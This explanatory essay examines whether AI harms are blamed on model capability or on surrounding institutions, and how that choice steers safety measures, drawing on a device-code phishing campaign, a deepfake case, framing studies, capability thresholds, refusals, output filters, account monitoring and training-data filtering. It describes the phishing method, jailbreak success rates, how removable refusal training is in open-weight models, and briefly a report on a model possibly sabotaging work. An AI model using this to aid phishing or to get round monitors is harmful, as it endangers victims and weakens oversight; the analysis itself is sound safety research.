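# How blaming harms on AI capability shapes which safety measures are pursued

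## The steps between an AI capability and a harm

When an AI system plays a part in a harm, such as a fraud or a faked sexual image, people explain the harm in two broad ways. Some blame what the AI can do, such as write convincing emails or make realistic pictures. Others blame the people who misuse it and the companies, laws and habits that let the misuse succeed. The first group tends to ask the AI's developer to change it or hold it back, while the second is more likely to ask a bank to delay payments or a website to take pictures down. Developers and governments have limited money and attention, so the explanation they settle on affects which safety measures they pursue.

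### One email and the people who could have stopped it

In April 2026 Microsoft described a phishing campaign in which attackers had used deceptive emails to break into many work accounts. They used generative AI to fit each email to the recipient's job, with topics such as invoices or manufacturing workflows. According to IMDA's *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), a Singapore government advisory, the attackers' pretext was that employees had to log in before opening a file.

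The attack abuses a real sign-in feature for devices, such as smart TVs and printers, that can't easily show a login screen. The device displays a short code, and the owner signs it in by typing the code into a browser on another device. In this campaign, the employee clicked a link, saw a code, and entered it on Microsoft's real sign-in page. But the code belonged to the attacker's session, so entering it gave the attacker access to the employee's account without the password. These codes expire after 15 minutes. Older versions of the scam put the code in the email and failed if the recipient opened it too late, but here the attackers' server generated a new code when the employee clicked the link. Once they had access, the attackers identified people with financial authority and searched their mail for wire transfer details and unpaid invoices.

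Many people could have broken this sequence. The employee could have pressed "Cancel" when the sign-in page asked whether this was the app they expected. The employer could have switched off device codes for staff who don't need them, as Microsoft recommends. An email filter could have caught the link, though the attackers routed it through reputable cloud services to make that harder. Those cloud services could have closed the attackers' accounts. The login system could have blocked the odd sign-in. Police could have pursued the sellers of EvilTokens, the criminal toolkit that Microsoft connects with the campaign. Cisco Talos' *ARToken inside an EvilTokens affiliate panel targeting Microsoft 365* lists the toolkit's price as $1,500 plus $500 a month. The company whose AI wrote the emails could have trained it to refuse, or watched for customers mass-producing fake invoices.

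*Phishing attacks*, a guide for organisations from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, advises against blaming employees who are tricked, like the one who typed in the code. People click because they are busy or stressed, and threatening to punish them doesn't prevent this but does make them slower to report mistakes. The guide instead recommends several layers of protection and describes how these worked at a financial company with about 4,000 employees. Criminals sent the company 1,800 emails carrying malicious software, and a filter stopped 1,750 of them. Of the 50 that got through, staff ignored or reported 36 and clicked on 14. In 13 of those 14 cases, the software failed because the devices were up to date. The company cleaned the one infected machine within hours.

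### The causal chain

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offer a general way to lay out such a sequence. They divide the path from an AI system to its bad effects into five steps, and their own running example is also a phishing attack:

1. **Development.** Somebody builds an AI system with a certain capability, here the ability to write persuasive text.
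2. **Diffusion.** The system becomes available to users.
3. **Use.** A criminal automates the writing of phishing emails, hoping to reach sensitive files at an arms manufacturer.
4. **Initial harm.** The emails work and the criminal gets the files.
5. **Impact.** The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

There are five kinds of intervention, one just before each step. Bernardi and colleagues give phishing examples only for the last three, so the first two rows below apply their general examples to phishing. The compensation scheme comes from a companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*.

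| Intervention | Step it acts on | Phishing example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Development | The developer trains its model to refuse requests for deceptive emails |
| Diffusion | Diffusion | The company offering the model removes customers who use it for phishing |
| Avoidance | Use | Employers make the names and contact details of staff harder to find |
| Defence | Initial harm | Employers train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let very few people open sensitive files |
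| Remedy | Impact | The manufacturer keeps false documents among the real ones; a scheme compensates victims |

Bernardi and colleagues class development and diffusion interventions as "capability-modifying". They call the other three "adaptation", which reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they have spread. Each of the three also takes the earlier steps as given. Defence deals with emails that the criminal has already sent, and remedy deals with the harm from emails that worked.

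These definitions lend themselves to a bit of arithmetic. Suppose the AI systems in the world stay as they are. Then

expected damage = *N* × *p* × *L*

where *N* is the number of harmful uses (say, phishing emails sent), *p* is the share that succeed, and *L* is the average loss from each success. Avoidance lowers *N*, defence lowers *p*, and remedy lowers *L*. A change in the AI shows up in the same formula: cheaper writing can raise *N*, and more convincing writing can raise *p*.

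The financial company's figures show how the factors multiply. Its defences, which were the filter, its staff and its updated devices, together brought *p* down to 1 in 1,800. Without the filter, staff would have clicked on 28% of the 1,800 emails, or 504, assuming the blocked emails were as convincing as the ones that got through. With one click in 14 leading to an infection, the company would have had 36 infected machines instead of one. If it had kept the filter but neglected its updates, it might have had 14.

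The formula oversimplifies by treating the factors as independent, when criminals respond to what defenders do. Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026), about an operation against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA, acknowledges that attackers often shift to another tool when a widely used one goes down. A measure that cuts *N* this month may therefore cut it by less the next.

### Two framings and three levels of measure

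The **capability framing** explains a harm mainly by what an AI model can do, and so treats the model as the thing to change. The **society framing** explains it mainly by the people, incentives and institutions around the model, and so treats those as the things to change. Both definitions include "mainly" because hardly anyone thinks that people played no part in the phishing email, or that the quality of its prose made no difference.

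Safety research is split in a similar way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for work on the general capabilities of models, such as the thresholds that Google DeepMind sets for how far a model can automate a cyberattack. They use "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which examines a product where people will use it, because the same robot poses different dangers in a care home and in a factory. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, treats capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the risk arises when a capability is combined with an attacker and a vulnerable system. People in either camp could accept this view, since it doesn't specify whether it is best to act on the capability, the attacker or the vulnerable system.

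Remedies come at three levels:

- A **model-level measure** changes the model itself. The developer might filter the data it trains on, or train it to refuse certain requests.
- A **provider-level measure** is a control run by the company that offers the model, such as a filter on its outputs, monitoring of accounts or a limit on who gets access.
- A **societal measure** is a change outside the AI product that reduces harm whatever the model can do. Payment delays, duties to take content down and criminal penalties all belong here.

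The EvilTokens toolkit illustrates the difference between provider-level measures and safeguards built into a model. Cisco Talos reports that the toolkit used two AI models to exploit the mailboxes it had broken into. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini translated emails, and Llama estimated how much money the criminals could get from each victim. OpenAI runs GPT-4o-mini on its own systems, so it can watch for abuse and close accounts. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's controls. The criminals used a copy hosted by a company called Groq, which could have cut them off. They could then have run Llama on their own machine, where no provider is watching and the only safeguards are those built into the model.

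Criminal prosecution is one example of a societal measure. In a 2026 case, CBS News reported in *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, US prosecutors announced the indictment of three people whom they accuse of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers. A prosecution like this may deter others from using AI the same way, but it doesn't change the AI the defendants allegedly used.

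The three levels correspond roughly to the steps in the causal chain. Model-level measures are development interventions, provider-level measures are mostly diffusion interventions, and societal measures cover avoidance, defence and remedy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats societal measures as a further layer behind technical safeguards, for cases where those safeguards fail or where problems arise from interactions that no developer controls. It describes current societal efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

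### Where the categories blur

Watermarks, hidden signals that mark a text, image or recording as AI-made, are hard to assign to a single type of intervention. Bernardi and colleagues list easily identifiable outputs as a development intervention, watermarking by the company that runs the model as a diffusion intervention, and tools for tracing where content came from as a defence. Watermarking spans these categories because it protects people only if the developer or provider puts the signal in and an email filter, a social media platform or a reader looks for it.

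Account bans are hard to classify. Bernardi and colleagues count them as diffusion, because a ban changes who has access to the system. Yet a company usually bans people after catching them in a harmful use, and a customer who expects to be caught may never try, so the ban also seems to work as avoidance. Bernardi and colleagues classify criminal penalties as avoidance for this reason, since the threat of punishment deters people before they act even though a court punishes them afterward. A ban also restricts a person and leaves the model unchanged, even though an AI company imposes it. The same is true of provider-level measures in general, which is a good reason to keep them separate from changes to the model.

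An AI capability can sometimes protect people from harm. Language models can write phishing emails and can also detect them, as Heiding and colleagues (2026) found when they tested five popular models as detectors in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*. An employer that scans its incoming mail with such a model is taking a societal measure, because the scan helps regardless of what tool the criminal used, but the scan also gets better as models become more capable.

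A safety measure's level depends on where the change takes effect, regardless of who orders or pays for it. If a parliament requires developers to train their models to refuse certain requests, that is a model-level measure, even though the law comes from society. Similarly, Microsoft acts at the provider level when it restricts an AI model it sells and at the societal level when it improves its email filter.

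### The comparison with climate change

Bernardi and colleagues compare their two groups of interventions to the two halves of climate policy. *Mitigation* cuts carbon dioxide emissions, while *adaptation* reduces the damage from the warming that happens anyway. The companion essay mentions flood defences and changes in which crops farmers grow as examples of adaptation. Changing a model or restricting access to it corresponds to cutting emissions, and stronger login checks correspond to flood defences. Few people now think a country must choose between mitigation and adaptation, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. They present adaptation to AI as a complement to work on capabilities.

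The climate movement was slow to accept adaptation. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner who has been reading about AI safety, says adaptation was "close to a dirty word" for years because talking about it sounded like giving up. Al Gore dismissed it in 1992 as a kind of laziness but had changed his mind by 2008. The campaigner wonders whether people who work on AI safety have a similar aversion.

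The cause of an AI harm is often disputed in a way that the cause of climate change is not. Scientists understand how carbon dioxide warms the planet, so two governments can agree on what is causing the damage and argue only about how to divide the money. Bernardi and colleagues concede that AI's part in a harm is often indirect, diffuse and hard to predict, far more so than with climate change or smoking. The phishing cases show the problem on a small scale. NCSC published its guide in 2018, years before criminals could buy fluent text from a chatbot, and the emails in its example already had good spelling and a plausible story about an urgent invoice. Staff clicked on 14 of the 50 that reached them. The tailored emails of 2026 may have done much better. Microsoft thinks the tailoring made people more likely to respond, but it attributes the campaign's higher success rate to automation and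 the freshly generated codes.

One could reasonably conclude from the same employee's case that AI models should refuse to write such emails, or that employers should switch off device codes. If the AI's wording made the difference, changing a few widely used models might protect millions of people who will never adjust a login setting. If the employee would also have clicked on a human-written email, that change would prevent very little, and blaming the AI's capability might have drawn effort away from a better fix.

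## How naming a cause points to a remedy

The phishing campaign needed a criminal toolkit, a login feature that accepts device codes, and employees who would type in a code they hadn't asked for. When people explain why something like this happened, they usually pick one of these factors, call it the cause, and treat the rest as background. Philosophers call this **causal selection**. The cause people pick usually has a strong influence on the remedy they choose.

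### Choosing one condition out of many

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that by singling out one cause of an event, people mark what they *should* change to get a different result, from among all the conditions they *could* change. A student who failed a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten her teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the second possibility is useful to her. Many philosophers have instead thought it arbitrary to single out one cause. Hitchcock and Knobe quote two of them: John Stuart Mill, who held in the nineteenth century that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions behind it, and David Lewis, who declined in 1973 to discuss what he called "invidious discrimination" among causes.

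Suppose a man copies a photo of a colleague from her public profile and pays a website to turn it into a realistic nude. The website runs an open-weight image model whose developer left sexual pictures in the training data. The man posts the result on a social media platform, and she reports it within the hour. The platform promises to remove such pictures within two days but takes nine, and by then most of her office has seen it. The photo, the model, the website, the man and the delay all contributed. Three well-known accounts of causal selection lead to different answers about which was the cause.

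In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that judges and ordinary speakers treat a factor as a cause, rather than a mere condition, when it is a deliberate human act or is abnormal in the setting. A fire needs oxygen as well as a dropped match, but oxygen is normally present, so people blame the match. If a roof falls in after a neighbour deliberately weakened its beams, they blame the neighbour rather than the beams. In the deepfake case, the man acted freely and deliberately, so on this account he is the cause and the model is a condition, like the beams.

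R. G. Collingwood's *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (2014), a reprint of a 1938 paper, distinguishes three senses of the word "cause". In the second, practical sense, the cause of an event is whatever we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent the event. Collingwood later gave the example of a car that skids on a bend and overturns. The driver thinks the cause was taking the corner too fast, the county surveyor blames the road surface, and the manufacturer blames the car's design. On this view the deepfake has no single cause. For the developer it is the training data, and for the platform's managers it is the nine-day delay. The woman might name her public profile, but people can control things without being at fault for them.

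Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people pick as the cause the factor that departs most from what is normal, where "normal" mixes what usually happens with what ought to happen. In an experiment they cite, a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one, though only assistants are allowed to. Readers rated their agreement that each person caused the problem on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

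Hitchcock and Knobe tested whether those readers were only expressing blame by giving 3,422 people two stories in which there was nobody to blame. In one, a doctor breaks hospital policy by approving a drug, a pharmacist also approves it, and the patient recovers. Readers still rated the doctor's decision higher than the pharmacist's as a cause of the recovery (3.9 against 2.5). In the other, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch a battery at once, and readers rated the wire that wasn't supposed to be there higher than the other wire (4.9 against 2.7). The 327 philosophers in the sample showed the same pattern.

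By this standard the man who made the deepfake is a strong candidate, since he did something plainly wrong. But a moderator who sees such uploads every day may find his unremarkable and name the delay as the cause, because it broke the platform's own rule. Someone who thinks developers should remove sexual pictures from their training data may name the model. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a study in which pro-life and pro-choice people made different causal judgments about acts meant to bring about the death of a fetus. People who disagree about what AI developers owe the public will probably disagree about the cause of a deepfake for the same reason, even if they agree on the facts.

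These intuitions are an imperfect guide to choosing a remedy. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* reviews the experiments and finds that people often select a good place to intervene, but sometimes select causes they shouldn't, given that goal. The experiments also use simple everyday scenes, with two pens or two wires. People also select causes for more than one purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes selecting a condition to explain an outcome from selecting one to settle who is responsible for it. The man may be the one responsible and still be a poor place to intervene, if he posted anonymously and the police can't find him.

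### Causal stories and frames

The political scientist Deborah Stone studied how people select a cause for a problem when they have something to gain from the choice. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), she argued that political actors compete to have their account of a problem accepted because the winning account determines who is blamed and who gets the authority to fix the problem. She sorted these accounts into four types.

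*Developing Causal Stories*, from a public administration textbook, gives examples of Stone's four types of cause. Hurricanes are an accidental cause, and cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm are an intentional one. An American school law is an inadvertent cause, because its focus on reading and maths led schools to cut funding for gifted pupils. Mechanical causes are things with "no will of their own" that people have "designed, programmed, or trained" to produce certain results. This definition closely fits an AI model, although Stone wasn't writing about generative AI.

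The same deepfake can illustrate all four types:

| Type of story | The deepfake told this way | Remedy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Some misuse comes with every new technology, and she was unlucky | Support for victims |
| Intentional | The man wanted to humiliate her | Prosecute him |
| Mechanical | The website's software did what its owner built it to do, which is undress anyone in a photo | Shut the website or change the model |
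| Inadvertent | The developer released an image model for artists and didn't foresee this use | Test models for misuse before release |

The capability framing is usually a mechanical story and sometimes an inadvertent one. The society framing can take several forms, since the man's act was intentional but the platform's slow response might be an inadvertent result of cutting its moderation team to save money. A mechanical story can also move blame away from people. In 2018, human error led Hawaii to send a false warning of a missile attack, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction.

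Stone's scheme works best when there is somebody to name. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026), a study of AI policy in American states, points out that diffuse harms rarely come with the organised groups and identifiable culprits that her account centres on. A general loss of trust in photographs, for example, lacks the victim and perpetrator that a single fake nude has, so it is harder to tell a story about it that leads to a remedy.

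The communication scholar Robert Entman gave a widely used definition of framing in 1993. He wrote that framing a subject means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a recommended treatment. A news story doesn't have to include all four. The headline "AI app undresses women" gives a problem and a cause, and readers can infer the remedy. The headline "Platform left fake nude up for nine days" is equally true of the same case, but readers who start from it are likely to want a different remedy.

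### From "the harm needed it" to "change it"

Much of the capability framing's appeal comes from a short argument. The harm would not have happened without the AI capability, so developers should change the capability. The first statement can be true and the second false. The woman's picture also needed a public photo to work from, and few people would conclude that women should stop posting photos. The argument needs three more premises:

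1. **Control.** Somebody can change the capability, and the people who would misuse it will then be without it.
2. **Substitutes.** Those people won't get much the same result in another way.
3. **Cost.** The change costs less than other ways of preventing the same amount of harm, counting the good uses it spoils.

Control fails in the deepfake case if the website has already downloaded the model. The developer can remove sexual pictures from the next version's training data, but that won't change the website's copy.

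The substitutes premise is easy to overlook because a tool can cause a harm that would have happened without it. Hitchcock and Knobe describe an assassin who poisons a victim's drink while a second assassin stands ready to do it if the first doesn't. The first assassin caused the death, but stopping him would not have saved the victim. If the man would have gone to another website, the one he used is like the first assassin. The harm required some tool of that kind, but not that particular website.

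Suppose people make 1,000 fake nudes in a year, 800 of which would not exist without AI, and one developer's model produces 240 of those 800. The developer then completely removes the model's ability to make them, but people use other tools to make two-thirds of the 240. The removal would prevent 80 pictures, a tenth of those that required AI.

Two harms that a model can't reliably recognize can still call for different remedies, because refusal may block much more legitimate use in one case than in the other. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare phishing with sexual deepfakes. A phishing email reads like any other email, and the malicious part is usually the web page or attachment, which the model never sees. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write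 any emails. An image model can't tell whether the person in a photo has consented, so it would have to refuse all nudity. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that restriction worthwhile, and many developers impose it, but refusing to write any emails is much harder to justify.

We can't get the cost premise from ordinary intuitions about causation. Hitchcock and Knobe say that their criteria for naming a cause have nothing to do with economic cost. They contrast these criteria with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's proposal to name as the cause whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply.

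The society framing has the same gaps. Someone might argue that the harm could not have happened without the platform's delay, so the law should force platforms to act faster. That conclusion holds only if the platform can find every copy of the picture, the man cannot post it on a less strict site, and the faster process does not take down so many lawful pictures that the harm outweighs the benefit.

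### Experiments on frames and remedies

The wording of a news report may affect which remedies people choose, even if it doesn't change these premises. Psychologists have tested this, mostly with crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a made-up city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who answered in the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% in the virus group. The others proposed social reform, such as better schools. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the figures.

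The gap was about as large in a second experiment that changed only one word (71% against 54%, among 253 people). In a third, 236 people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read the report without either metaphor. The two groups answered alike, so having the word in mind wasn't enough to produce the gap. Thibodeau and Boroditsky then asked 178 people which aspect of the problem they would investigate, and 40% of the beast group chose police or prisons, compared with 22% of the virus group. The metaphor had no effect when it came at the end of the report instead of the beginning. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the same researchers found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies.

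Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that the design allowed other explanations. The Addison report had no neutral version for comparison, and it contained further metaphors that suited both a beast and a virus, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". Steen and colleagues added a version that simply called crime "a problem", wrote versions without the extra metaphors, and in two of their four experiments asked people for their preferences both before and after reading the report.

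The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. The first three, one in the Netherlands and two in the United States, had about 250 people each and could have missed a small effect. The fourth had 1,026, enough for about an 80% chance of detecting one. On a scale from 0 (two reform measures) to 2 (two enforcement measures), its averages were 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was simply called a problem. Reading about crime did move people toward enforcement. In the first American experiment, the average rose from 0.75 before the report to 1.15 after it, whichever version people read.

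The original pair replied with new experiments in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). They reported that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies, and that the metaphors still influenced it. Perhaps a metaphor matters for some readers at some times, but after four failures to find the effect, one word can't be relied on to move opinion by 17 or 18 points.

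Shanto Iyengar's work on television news, collected in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), is closer to the dispute over AI. He showed people news reports on subjects such as poverty and crime. Episodic reports followed a particular person or event, while thematic reports covered general trends and conditions. Viewers of episodic reports tended to hold individuals responsible, and viewers of thematic reports were more likely to hold society or the government responsible, though the strength of the effect varied by subject. The reports differed in content as well as wording, which may be why the effect was easier to find.

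An experiment on AI also suggests that content matters more than wording. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 718 Americans who read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. One version used humanlike wording, for instance that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading the articles, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI itself by responsibility for harms described in short accounts. The wording made no substantial difference to these rankings, or to views on losing control of AI, AI replacing workers or safety testing.

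Another 97 participants read articles warning of AI catastrophe. They became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make it safe, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. The data favoured "no change" over "change" by about 5 to 1 for users and 3 to 1 for developers. At least after one sitting, alarm about AI didn't lead participants to put more blame on the companies that make it. The rankings didn't include a slow platform, a careless bank or a missing law, so Hou and colleagues could not have detected a move toward the society framing. They also didn't ask people to choose between changing models and changing anything else.

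People also choose frames to suit problems they already have. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined 57 interviews with AI professionals with an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. It identified four difficulties that led people to adopt particular frames for AI, one of which was deciding who is responsible for its effects on society. If people choose frames this way, they may sometimes settle on a preferred remedy before they settle on an account of the cause.

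### The argument from convenience

Narayanan and Kapoor make that kind of charge against the capability framing. They ask why the belief that safety is a property of the model has lasted, and answer: "Because it would be convenient for everyone if it were true!" If it were, companies could decide with confidence whether a model was safe to release, and researchers could work on safety with the technical methods they already have. Liability would also be simple, since a company would owe damages only if its model's safety guarantees failed. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc (2023), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, was harsher. Published after the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park, it argued that discussion centred on the most advanced models was coming to look like "safety washing".

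The opposite suspicion is just as easy to raise. If sexual deepfakes are the fault of the men who make them and the platforms that host them, the developer can keep selling its model while the police, the platforms and the victims deal with the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, yet they concede that such defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". Everyone has to learn, for example, that a realistic video may be fake. They think developers have a moral duty to share this burden because developers profit from the good uses, but that no legal tool exists to make them do so.

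Governments also name causes that suit them. Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI policy documents from 19 American states and interviewed members of North Carolina's AI council. The enacted and proposed enforcement provisions they found targeted offenders, creators and developers, while North Carolina's plan offers recommendations for dealing with harms from the state's own AI systems. Gaikwad and colleagues think divided authority and limited staff help explain this, and they don't attribute it to bad faith.

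Either framing can be convenient for the people who hold it and still be true. A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the setting where people use it, and objects to blanket statements that exclude either. Convenience is, however, a reason to check who supplies the evidence on control, substitutes and cost. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the testing of models for misuse, because a developer that finds a misuse it can't prevent would have to admit that it released the model anyway. A platform that blames AI models for fake nudes has a similar reason not to publish how long reported images stay up.

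## The case for acting on the model

Model-level and provider-level measures are attractive mainly because one change to a model reaches all its users, whereas each employer in the phishing campaign had to switch off device codes for itself. This reach matters most when institutions can't adapt in time, or when a harm is too severe for anyone to learn from the first case.

### Reach, speed and severity

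A handful of companies make the most capable models, so an improvement at one of them quickly reaches many people. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, aimed at getting help with hacking. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59% of requests, while its new model, Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI made this change in training, so it helps protect a small hospital that has never heard of Astra as well as a bank with its own security team.

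Experts also tend to look to developers to address AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, but gave most responsibility for addressing them to governance bodies, such as regulators, and the developers of general-purpose AI. Their judgment about who should act is weaker support for changing models than evidence that such changes work.

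Societies adapt to new technologies, but slowly. Bernardi and colleagues point to Britain, where pedestrian collisions and smoking both rose for years before they fell. Speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce road deaths. Societies may not have that much time to adapt to AI. Korzekwa (2023) warned in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that AI "may become very dangerous before it becomes well understood".

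Slow adaptation is tolerable when each failure is small. The financial company that let through one malicious email in 1,800 cleaned the infected machine within hours and could then improve its defences. The same failure rate could be disastrous with attempts to start a pandemic, where a single success might kill millions of people. OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks reflect this concern. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises them as covering only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. He objects that this leaves out anything OpenAI can't name and measure in advance.

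Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. If organisations take no additional measures, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or deceiving people. With practical safeguards in place, five risks still exceeded 10%. These figures summarise opinions, and "catastrophe" covers events as different as a million deaths and $100 billion in losses. The five risks also include inequality and environmental harm, which refusal training would not fix. The survey gives a reason to worry about severe harm, but it supports acting on the model only for some of the risks.

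### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI and Anthropic manage severe risks with **capability thresholds**, which are levels of ability, described in advance, at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

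Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and the process shows how a threshold leads to a decision.

1. **Define the threshold.** A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. One is that it can find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The other is that it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.
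2. **Evaluate the model.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on that test and used two zero-days that it discovered along the way. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke into both.
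3. **Add the required safeguards.** OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It isolated its training systems more strictly, trained Astra to refuse more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.
4. **Decide on release.** A group of OpenAI's safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. OpenAI concluded that it could release Astra, but it limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, with access for more defenders to follow.

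The weakness is that the company sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results. The tests can also become hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage work.

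Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and regular risk reports. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, which is a weaker assurance than the 2023 commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, was the ninth version in less than three years. Frequent revision lets a company correct its mistakes but makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to its commitments.

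Laws have begun to require some of these voluntary practices. According to GovAI, company frameworks provided a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. The details below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

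| Law | What it adds for frontier models | When |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | These powers began in August 2026 |
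| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers undergo independent audits every year | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The California and New York laws rely heavily on frameworks that developers write for themselves. Illinois also requires a regular outside check, and the EU goes further by giving a regulator the power to examine a model and keep it off the market.

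### What each safeguard can know

When a model refuses a request, it usually has only the conversation to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor stressed this limit in AI Snake Oil. Their examples included phishing and a propagandist who asks for an accurate news summary and adds the misleading context afterward. But they made an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Refusal training works best for requests like these, which hardly anyone makes for a good reason.

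Refusals also sometimes fail. If each jailbreak attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra has other safeguards behind its refusals, but the example shows why providers don't rely on the model alone.

Many providers add filters, separate models that read users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic's plans from 2024 describe a filter that updates its score as the answer appears, so it can intervene before the answer is complete. A slower check follows: a model that needs little compute scans the text and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. When someone finds a way around a filter, the company can update the filter without retraining the main model. But a filter that reads the same conversation as the main model has no extra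 information about what the user will do next.

Account monitoring can detect misuse that a single request doesn't reveal. One request for an invoice email is ordinary, but 500 such requests in the names of different companies are suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor consider monitoring a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes trace a real attack to the account behind it. OpenAI combines monitoring with refusals by having Astra decline a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. But monitoring often catches people only after they have done harm, and a provider can't see what they do with another company's model.

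Developers can't filter or monitor the use of a model once someone has downloaded it, and anyone who has its parameters can undo its refusal training with a small amount of fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models therefore need a safeguard that is harder to remove, and the most promising one is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning.

### Filtering the training data

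In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave one model all the data. For the others, they compiled a list of specialist terms and flagged any document containing two or more of them.

The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final stage to a small AI classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

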